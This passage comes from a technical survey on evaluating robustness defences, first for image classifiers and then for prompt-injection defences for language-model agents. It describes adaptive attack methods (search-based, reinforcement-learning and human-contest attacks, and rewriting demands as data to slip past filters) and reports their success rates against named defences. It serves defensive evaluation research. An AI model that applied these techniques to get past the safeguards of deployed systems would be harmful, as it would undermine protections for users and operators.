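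Zhang and colleagues report success rates on CIFAR-100 of 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for their adaptive attack. Both rates include images that the model misclassified without any attack, about 36% of the total. The contrast is greater when these are excluded, because AutoAttack reduced the number of correctly classified images by about a quarter and the adaptive attack reduced it by almost four fifths.

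### Networks with a front end

A defence can also obstruct AutoAttack without any component that looks suspicious. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-denoising network in front of an existing classifier. They adversarially trained only this front end, for at most one pass through the data and with tiny updates. The front end hardly changes the image, and gradients can pass through it normally, but the combined network became unusually resistant to gradient attacks.

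Because the front end changes so little, an attacker can ignore it, compute the attack on the classifier behind it and use the result on the full network. The last column below gives the accuracy under these attacks. All attacks have a limit of 8/255, and the figures come from 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a margin of error of up to about six points. Each ensemble has three networks and uses one, chosen at random, for each prediction.

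| Network with front end | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, ordinary classifier | 91% | 75% | About 1% | 0% |
| Ensemble, ordinary classifiers | 91% | Not reported | 70% | 3% |
| Single, classifier adversarially trained at 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Ensemble, classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

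The full suite did not overestimate the robustness of the single network with an ordinary classifier, because the suite includes Square Attack, which does not need gradients. The ensembles weaken Square Attack too, because it compares the classifier's responses before and after a small change, and random switching between networks makes these comparisons unreliable. The last ensemble in the table scored 90.8%, far above the best model on the RobustBench list, but its true robust accuracy was at most about 18%.

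The combination of masked gradients and randomness defeated both parts of the suite; randomness alone was not enough. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three types of network without front ends. AutoAttack worked as it should on these, reducing the ensembles' accuracy to slightly below their members' average under PGD.

RobustBench would reject the ensembles because they are random, but the single networks satisfy all three conditions. One of them, with a classifier adversarially trained at 8/255, scored 60.8% under AutoAttack and 43.6% under the bypassing attack. The higher score would rank it about 29th on the RobustBench list, and the lower one would rank it near the bottom. Adding the front end and training it briefly was enough to inflate the score by about 17 points within the rules.

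### The dispute over automatic evaluation

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than the strongest possible attack. They argue that without a reliable test that needs no tuning, the field cannot tell good ideas from bad ones. A manual evaluation depends on the evaluator's skill and patience, so one defence may look better than another only because its attackers gave up earlier. Croce and colleagues also point to RobustML, an earlier website that relied on volunteers to contribute adaptive evaluations. These did not arrive often enough to give a comprehensive picture of the field.

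Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because the evaluator has to work out how each defence might fail. According to Boytsov and colleagues, Tramèr's group had already noted in 2020 that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several models whose accuracy under adaptive attacks was nearly zero. The front-end networks support the Tramèr group's more general claim that someone can build a defence against any given attack without making the model robust.

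Hand-made attacks can also exaggerate a defence's weakness. This happened in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report, where an error let the attack change pictures by up to ten times the permitted amount. One of the defence's developers found the error. A widely used suite is less likely to contain such an error because many people have checked its code.

The two sides have moved closer together. The RobustBench website of 2020 claimed that evaluators could estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks" if they restricted the models, while the later documentation says "mostly without". Croce and Hein both contributed to the 2024 re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", which concludes that AutoAttack alone is not sufficient. Boytsov and colleagues still consider automatic evaluation a useful baseline. The evidence supports using AutoAttack to compare deterministic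 networks of familiar kinds, where its errors seem small and similar, but not relying on it for a defence with a new mechanism, even one built from ordinary components.

### Warning flags and external evaluations

RobustBench includes a check intended to detect when its standard test, AutoAttack, fails. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Gradient attacks should do at least as well as Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so a clear gain from Square Attack suggests that the gradients are masked. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after testing a k-WTA network, whose accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once. The network's true robust accuracy was probably lower still, since an attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced a similar network's accuracy to 0.16%.

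The warning would also have flagged the single front-end network that scored 60.8%, because Square Attack lowered its accuracy by almost 22 points. The warning is less useful for randomised models, because AutoAttack recommends a version of the suite for them that contains only gradient attacks, which leaves no Square Attack result to compare. Boytsov and colleagues add that the message recommending this version is easy to miss. A warning also does not prove that a score is wrong. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine models in Croce and Hein's study, including the one whose score was within 0.64 points of a proven bound.

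RobustBench also invites anyone to submit the results of a stronger attack. Its leaderboard has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack and for the lowest accuracy known from any attack. A stronger attack seems to have corrected the score of MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations inside an adversarially trained network. Its developers reported that it raised one network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. RobustBench lists the modified network at 68.94%, about two points below the original.

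Such corrections depend on people choosing to attack a particular entry. The leaderboard reports an external attack only if it does better than AutoAttack. If the two columns show the same figure, readers cannot tell whether several experts have tried to lower it and failed or nobody has tried.

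## What language-model defences learn from fixed attack prompts

AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks, but it computes new adversarial images for each classifier it tests. Many tests of language-model defences instead send the same written prompts to every defence. Researchers collect these prompts from competitions and papers and release them as public datasets. Developers need examples of attacks to build a defence, so they use the datasets for training as well as testing.

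### From attack prompts to training data

A prompt classifier is a small model that labels incoming text as harmless or an attack before the language model sees it. Its developers train it on a mix of attack prompts and ordinary requests. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that most developers kept their training data private. They therefore assembled their own training set from 20 public datasets, with some additions, totalling 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks.

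StruQ and SecAlign defend against prompt injection by training the language model itself to follow its developer's instruction and ignore any instruction in the data it is working on. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates instruction from data with reserved markers and filters those markers out of the data so that an attacker cannot imitate them. It then fine-tunes the model on a public set of ordinary tasks, half of them unchanged. In the other half, wherever a task comes with data, it adds an instruction from another task to the end of the data. Half of these additions also include a fake answer to the original instruction, so that the added instruction looks like the start of a new request. The correct output is always the answer to the original instruction, so the model is trained to carry on with its task rather than to refuse.

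Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also show the model what it should not write. Each training example has an input $x$ with a planted instruction, a desired answer $y_w$ to the trusted instruction, and an undesired answer $y_l$ to the planted one. Training minimises

$$
-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).
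$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the desired answer becomes more likely relative to the undesired one. As in StruQ, the planted instruction always comes at the end of the data.

The main security tests for both defences also placed a command at the end of the data, because earlier work had found that this position worked best for attackers. Handwritten attacks of this kind succeeded at most 2% of the time.

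### Why a shortcut can fit the training data

In every SecAlign training example, the planted instruction is both untrusted and the last instruction in the input. The model could learn to follow only instructions in the trusted part, or to ignore the last instruction wherever it appears. Both rules give the desired answer on every training example and on every test with a command at the end of the data. Nothing in the training objective favours the rule the developers wanted, as is also the case for image classifiers trained on a one-step attack.

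Classifiers can learn shortcuts from wording. Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 4,000 harmless requests, and the word "ignore" appears in 600 of the attacks but only 8 of the harmless requests. A classifier that labels every text containing the word as an attack is right about 600 of those 608 texts, or about 99%, even though people often use "ignore" in harmless questions.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, use mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another, to describe when defences learn shortcuts. They expect shortcuts when a surface feature gives much more information about the training label than the writer's intent does. This cannot happen if the labels record intent correctly, because intent then determines the label. But a defence can still learn a shortcut if a surface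 feature predicts the label almost as well as intent does and is easier to learn.

### Three hypotheses and harmless test prompts

Li and colleagues tested three hypotheses about what defences learn:

- Position: a defended model is more likely to reject a harmless task if it comes later in the prompt.
- Trigger words: words common in attacks make a defence more likely to reject a harmless prompt.
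- Topic: a defended model does worse on harmless tasks from subjects missing from its defence training.

Researchers applied StruQ and SecAlign to Llama 3 and Mistral, and tested five prompt classifiers for trigger words. All the test prompts were harmless, and each set was meant to vary only one feature.

The position test used prompts containing two unrelated questions from the same collection, with each answer scored separately. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; GPQA, which contains expert-level science questions; and AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The table gives refusal rates for MMLU and GPQA.

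| Model | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

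All four defended models refused the second question far more often than the first. With StruQ, Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU was 60% for first questions and 5% for second ones. The AIME results were similar, but there were only 30 problems and no model solved any of them. In another test, Li and colleagues put five MMLU questions in each of 173 prompts. Mistral with StruQ answered far fewer questions from the second position onwards, while the undefended model's response rate was stable.

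Li and colleagues counted any response from which they could not extract an answer as a refusal, which helps explain why undefended Mistral "refused" 24% of first GPQA questions. A defended model that "refused" the second question may simply have skipped it, as its training would suggest. The descriptions of the procedure also conflict on whether the undefended models were given the questions in pairs or one at a time. If they were given them one at a time, the 4% for undefended Llama 3 is not a fair comparison for StruQ's 90%. The gap between StruQ's own 6% and 90% does not depend on how the undefended models were tested.

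For Llama 3, position may not be the only cause. The prompt placed the second question in a section labelled "input", the label that SecAlign's developers later used for untrusted data. The trusted instruction asked for both answers, so skipping the second was still a mistake, but the model may have skipped it because of the label. For Mistral, both questions were in a single block, so a label can't explain the rise from 1.1% to 89.6%. SecAlign's original version for Mistral's instruction-tuned model separated instruction and data with only a space. If Li and colleagues trained their version the same way, it had little except position to distinguish instructions from data.

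The trigger-word test ran the classifiers on 113 harmless sentences, each containing three words typical of attacks, and then on the same sentences with those words removed. Ordinary harmless prompts served as a comparison. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly reported an attack.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Sentences with trigger words | Same sentences without them |
|---|---|---|---|
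| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

ProtectAIv2 provides the clearest evidence, since removing these words eliminated more than half of its false alarms. Deepset's false alarms hardly changed, so the words cannot be their main cause.

The evidence on trigger words is weaker for StruQ and SecAlign. Li and colleagues asked the language models to classify each sentence as an attack or not, which neither defence trains a model to do. Of the 113 sentences, undefended Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none. They write that a single trigger word raised refusals by 40–50% in both fine-tuned models and classifiers. But each sentence had three such words, and only ProtectAIv2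 and LakeraGuard showed a rise of that size. They also report, without giving figures, that comparable technical terms had no such effect.

The topic hypothesis has the least support. Averaged over the three question collections, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%, respectively. But Li and colleagues did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. They say these results come from single questions, yet five of the six averages match those from the position test, so the position effect may explain much of the drop. Accuracy on first MMLU questions also fell, by 8 to 16 points, which suggests some general loss of ability. Nothing links this loss to topic, and the original StruQ and SecAlign training used general-purpose tasks rather than a narrow set of security topics.

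The study used no attacks, so it measures false refusals and gives some evidence of what the defences learned, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they miss. A model that skips the last instruction may stop every attack placed at the end of the data. An attacker might get around this rule by placing the attack elsewhere, but only a test with attacks can show whether that works.

### Changing the training examples

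SecAlign's developers later changed where they planted instructions during training and found more direct evidence that a model can learn to ignore instructions based on their position. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the planted instructions always at the end of the input. Without any attack, it completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. In one example, the user's request to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment was the last instruction in the input, after several from the developer, and the model returned an empty reply.

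They then moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. The model now completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks still rarely succeeded. The source of the training answers also mattered. When they varied the position but took those answers from an older language model, as SecAlign had done, the model again completed 15.5% of the tasks.

The original SecAlign evaluation was unlikely to reveal this failure. Its developers acknowledged that each usefulness test contained only one instruction, and that they did not know how the model would handle several legitimate ones. A model that skipped the last of several instructions could therefore still do well on both the security and usefulness tests.

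Training on harmless examples alone prevents a model from memorising attack phrases, but it may still learn other shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller Llama 3 model on about 2,300 such examples, then tested it on attacks. The model became much more resistant, but its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the texts in the trusted and untrusted sections. Apparently, which instruction it followed depended on the type of task, such as a grammar check, rather than on the section.

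Adding swapped examples to the training data improved resistance further, but Wang and colleagues then found that the model had learned a second shortcut, giving special weight only to the text nearest the beginning. In one attack test, adding a general sentence or two before the developer's main instruction reduced the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Each word or word fragment in the input has a position number, and moving the main instruction's numbers further from the start had a similar effect even though the text stayed the same.

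More varied examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect such fixes to be needed indefinitely. They propose leaving a large gap between the position numbers of trusted and untrusted text, which gives the model a clearer signal of the boundary between them.

### Tests for over-blocking and PIGuard

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure over-blocking, the rejection of harmless inputs, in prompt classifiers. They ranked words by frequency in attack datasets and in harmless ones, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the attacks. Three human reviewers and the language model GPT-4o-mini narrowed the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, which Li and Liu checked by hand. A third of the sentences contained one of the words, a third contained two, and a third contained three. Li and colleagues later took their 113 trigger-word sentences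 from this test.

The table gives the share of correct decisions on NotInject, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks. I added a hypothetical classifier that labels everything harmless.

| Classifier | NotInject | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 41.6% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 77.2% |
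| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Labels everything harmless | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

A protocol that counted only detected attacks would rank PromptGuard first, even though it flagged 99% of the NotInject sentences. The average is also flawed, because two of its three parts score higher when a classifier lets harmless text through, so the useless classifier in the last row beats ProtectAIv2, the best earlier open classifier in the comparison.

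InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own classifier, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, renamed for publication. Its design aims directly at over-blocking:

1. Train a classifier on the collected attacks and harmless texts.
2. Give it every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. None is an attack by itself, so any that it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the flagged items.
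4. Add these sentences to the training data and train the classifier again from the beginning.

This raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3% without reducing attack detection. A standard method for removing shortcuts did nearly as well on NotInject, at 86.7%, but reduced attack detection from 76.0% to 65.5%. Li and Liu had earlier added 435 generated attacks to the training data, in formats such as emails and tables. These made up less than 1% of the data and improved attack detection, but lowered accuracy on NotInject by 11 points.

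Li and Liu avoided training on NotInject, but their additional training sentences closely resemble it. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets from the same prompt, with one, two or three suspicious words in each sentence. Accuracy rose by 23 points on NotInject but by only 4 on the ordinary harmless prompts, which came from other sources. Some difference is natural, because NotInject concentrates on the error that the method corrects. Testing on human-written sentences with the same suspicious words would show how much of the 23-point gain depends on GPT-4o-mini's style.

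Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, introduced a benchmark that tests both attack detection and over-blocking in the context of particular applications. Existing classifiers did badly on both. They then trained a classifier, CaptureGuard, on data from their own generator, and it made far fewer errors of both kinds on their test sets. They also report good results on external benchmarks, which are better evidence that the improvement extends beyond their own data.

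## Testing with attackers that adapt to the defence

A defence that has learned to recognise a fixed set of attack prompts may fail as soon as someone rewrites one of them. An adaptive test lets the attacker do this rewriting. The evaluator tries an attack on the defended system, looks at the outcome, changes the attack and tries again. Three settings turn a static test into an adaptive one:

- knowledge: whether the attacker knows which defence is running and how it works;
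- feedback: what the attacker sees after each attempt, from bare success or failure to the agent's reasoning and a filter's internal scores;
- budget: how many attempts, how much computation and how much human work the attacker may use.

A static test typically gives the attacker no knowledge of the defence, no feedback and one attempt per task.

Feedback helps an attacker decide which failed attack to develop further. Suppose that ten different attacks have all failed. An attacker who sees only the failures can do little but guess which one to pursue. If the attacker also sees that a filter rated nine of them 99% suspicious and the tenth 60%, the tenth is the obvious choice.

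### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences. Two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

| Family | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
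| Prompting | Adds markers, reminders or instructions to the model's input | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: 95% or more; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks | StruQ: every case tested; Circuit Breakers: 100%; Meta-SecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Screens text with a separate model | ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 95% |

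The researchers used four kinds of attacker, which all propose attacks, score them, keep the best and revise them. The gradient attacker, which they used only on RPO, calculates which word fragments to change. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes attacks and is trained to favour those that score well. The researchers gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attacks, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best attacks. The search uses up to 800 queries per scenario.

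The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them succeeded in each challenge. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers did not tell them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

Results from the two kinds of test differ most for Meta-SecAlign. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. It succeeded in all of them against Llama 3.3 70B, the model Meta-SecAlign was made from. The median successful search took 37 queries against Meta-SecAlign and 14 against Llama, so the training more than doubled the number of queries typically needed but barely lowered the attack's success rate.

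The next table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search attack on 80 scenarios, for two underlying models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
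| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to this model would have shown a 0% attack success rate, whether or not it worked. The search attack does show differences between the defences. The researchers conclude that prompting defences add no robustness to the undefended model. This is nearly true for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of this reduction may be due to chance, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs.

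The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about this check, and in 95% when given the defence's paper and code. Keeping the method secret therefore protected at most about a fifth of the scenarios, and would do so only until someone published it.

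People did better than the search attack in the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares one run of a program with the combined efforts of up to about 500 people. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

Most of the participants' submissions failed. In one scenario, 11.1% succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 9 on average to succeed without MELON and 250 with it. But with PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. This is probably because different people attempted the two challenges, or the same people had improved with practice, rather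 than because the filter helped the attackers.

### A cheaper attacker with less feedback

Someone who plants text in a hotel review usually cannot watch the agent that reads it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic attacker for this situation. The attacker has information about what kinds of defence exist, but not about which one is running. It also has no access to the user's request, so it must write one text that works for several possible requests. Its only feedback is the number of requests for which the text succeeded.

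The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the five best attempts so far, proposes reasons why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. It does this six times for each target. Each new attempt must be tested on every request in which the agent reads it, so six iterations can take dozens of agent runs.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five main models, using 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out the office setting because in more than half of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

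| Defence | Type | Benign utility | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompting | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
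| Progent | System-level | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | System-level | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard removes sentences that look like planted instructions. It stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo got past it by writing the attacker's demand as ordinary data, with no sentence that reads as a command. System-level defences depend less on recognising an attack because they limit what the agent may do. Progent restricts the agent's tools, DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance, and ROPE (by some of the researchers behind AutoDojo) and CaMeL track where the values in each action come from. DRIFT also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an adaptive attacker can try to deceive that model.

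Strong protection often greatly reduced benign utility. PIGuard lowered it by 23 points and CaMeL by 40. Progent lowered it by only 3.5 points on the first benchmark, but on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 46.7% to 6.7%.

In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack, although it had the fixed attack as a starting point. Ma and colleagues did not allow it to return any starting text unchanged, because they wanted to measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would use whichever text works better. An attacker could therefore succeed against the undefended agent at least 58.6% of the time, not 52.4%, and a fall from 58.6% to 52.4% is not evidence that a defence works.

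PIGuard's 28.0% is the highest result among the five models and comes from the oldest, GPT-4o-mini. On the other four, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard ranged from 0.8% to 10.5%. For DRIFT, the rise from 2.6% to 6.4% is a rise from about 10 cases to about 25 out of 389, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, or from one case to six. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and warn against reading much into small differences.

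### Requests that leave the decision to the data

Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. Ma and colleagues divided requests into three groups. Fully specified requests state the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to a given one. Other requests state the action but leave details to outside data, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The vaguest leave even the action open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

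On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases, 31.1% of those with open details and 54.2% of those with an open action. The last group is hard for a filter because the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds in the data. The fixed attack's success rates against the undefended model rose in the same order (43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5%), so adaptation did not create the pattern. Attack success against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at about 10% or below in all three groups.

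The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of requests in the benchmark. With the same defence and attack, PIGuard's 28.0% would have been about 34% if the three groups had been equally common. But the figure for open actions is uncertain because it comes from only four user requests and 24 attack cases. Three of the four requests are from the Slack setting, so the effect of vagueness is hard to separate from that of the setting. AgentDyn has 114 such cases, and the pattern appeared in two of its three settings.

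### An uneven gap between fixed and adaptive attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate across the defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. The gap on Llama 3.1 8B was 11.5 points, and the average gap for the two models was 15.8 points.

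These gaps don't measure the effect of adaptation alone, because the two types of attack ran on different sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks took too many resources to run on that many, so He and colleagues ran them on 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to attack in them. Comparing defences under the same type of attack is safer, since each defence faced the same cases. The table gives averages over several attacks on Qwen3-4B.

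| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

PIGuard did best against the fixed attacks but was no better than having no defence once the attacks adapted. Prompt Sandwiching looked five times worse than PIGuard in the fixed test but was twice as good against adaptive attacks. The fixed test underestimated attack success by up to 30 points for some defences and not at all for others, and choosing a defence by its score does most harm when the error varies this way. The fixed test was still of some use, because Meta-SecAlign was among its three best defences and also had the lowest attack success rate under adaptive attack.

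### How good the automatic attackers are

A low success rate in an adaptive test can also mean that the attacker was weak. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* examines this possibility on agents with no added defence, using 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. One attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose word fragments to place around the attacker's instruction. The other, TAP, needs only black-box access. A language model writes several versions of an attack, a second model scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the best versions.

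On Qwen3-4B, the black-box attack TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and the gradient-based attack GCG 24.1%. In a smaller experiment, replacing word fragments at random worked about as well as choosing the replacements by gradient. Evaluators therefore do not yet have a white-box attack on agents as dependable as those on image classifiers, and they have to rely on searches whose strength is harder to judge.

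TAP's strength depended heavily on which language model wrote the attacks. When the researchers looked for one attack that would work across many tasks, GPT-5 reached the 45.2% success rate above, but GPT-5 Mini reached only 10.7%. An evaluator using only GPT-5 Mini would have thought the same agent four times safer. Similarly, a success rate measured with this year's attacker may be too low by next year, even if nobody changes the defended system.

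Attacker models sometimes refuse to help, and a careless evaluation would count these failures in the defence's favour. With GPT-5 Mini as the attacker, 37% of the unsuccessful searches ended with an empty text, until the researchers reduced this to 2% by changing the model's instructions. Occasionally the attacker wrote a text that warned the agent about the attack.

The scoring model was another weak point. It flagged every successful attack on Qwen3-4B as successful, but only 52.3% of the attacks it flagged had worked. Since a high score can end the search, TAP may stop at an attack that does not work.

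GPT-5 was much harder to attack than Qwen3-4B. The best version of TAP succeeded in 4.7% of runs, but when the researchers repeated the search four times, at least one run succeeded for 30% of the task pairs. GCG attacks prepared on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who develops these attacks on a small open model to save money therefore cannot treat their failure on a larger model as evidence of robustness. Time is a real constraint, since preparing a single general attack took about 2.4 hours with TAP and 22 hours with GCG.

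### The argument over knowledge and budget

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that an evaluation should determine whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break, so it allows the attacker a large amount of computation. A defence may legitimately rely on computational difficulty, as cryptography does, but the researchers do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day.

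Ma and colleagues reply that such tests show whether someone can break a defence in principle. They object that the attackers had full knowledge, expert human help and access to the defence's internal scores and the agent's reasoning. Most real attackers have none of these. Other researchers also cannot easily repeat an evaluation that depends on a contest with hundreds of people.

The part of this objection about human help seems overstated. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search attack ran without human guidance, and the contest was separate. The search also didn't usually need its large budget. Across the defences and models tested, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which an attacker with a modest budget could run.

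The criticism of the feedback is stronger, because a person who plants text on a website will rarely see a filter's scores. It is therefore reasonable to assume limited feedback when the system is closed. That assumption is doubtful when the developers have released the defence, because anyone can download an open filter such as PIGuard, install it in front of a similar agent and practise in private.

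When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo more feedback, its success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The added feedback included the filter's scores and the reason for each failure, and AutoDojo used it to optimise for getting past the filter, with texts that no longer persuaded the agent. The best possible attacker could simply ignore the extra information, so the fall shows a weakness of AutoDojo and gives no reason to think that hiding the scores is harmless. In the same setting, increasing the number of iterations from two to twelve raised the success rate modestly, from 26.0% to 30.8%.

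PIGuard's results in three adaptive evaluations show how much the choice of attacker, model and counting rule can matter.

| | Search with up to 800 queries | AutoDojo | Six adaptive attacks on 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against PIGuard | 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro; 49% on GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini; 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% on Qwen3-4B |
| Feedback | The agent's output and the filter's scores | Number of successes | The agent's behaviour |
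| What the rate measures | Scenarios in which the search found a text that worked | Cases in which a text shared by several requests worked | Average over attacks, in cases known to be vulnerable |

Each of these figures is at best a lower bound for its own setting, not PIGuard's success rate in general. A claim that a defence stops prompt injection is false if any attacker within the threat model regularly gets through, so a powerful attacker is the right test. Someone choosing between two defences needs to attack both equally hard, which is easier with an automatic attacker that is cheap to run. A limit on queries can also be realistic here, unlike a limit on the number of steps in an image attack, because each attempt on a live system may alert its operator. A developer who relies on such a limit should state it in the threat model and report how the attacker's success rate grows with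 the number of attempts.

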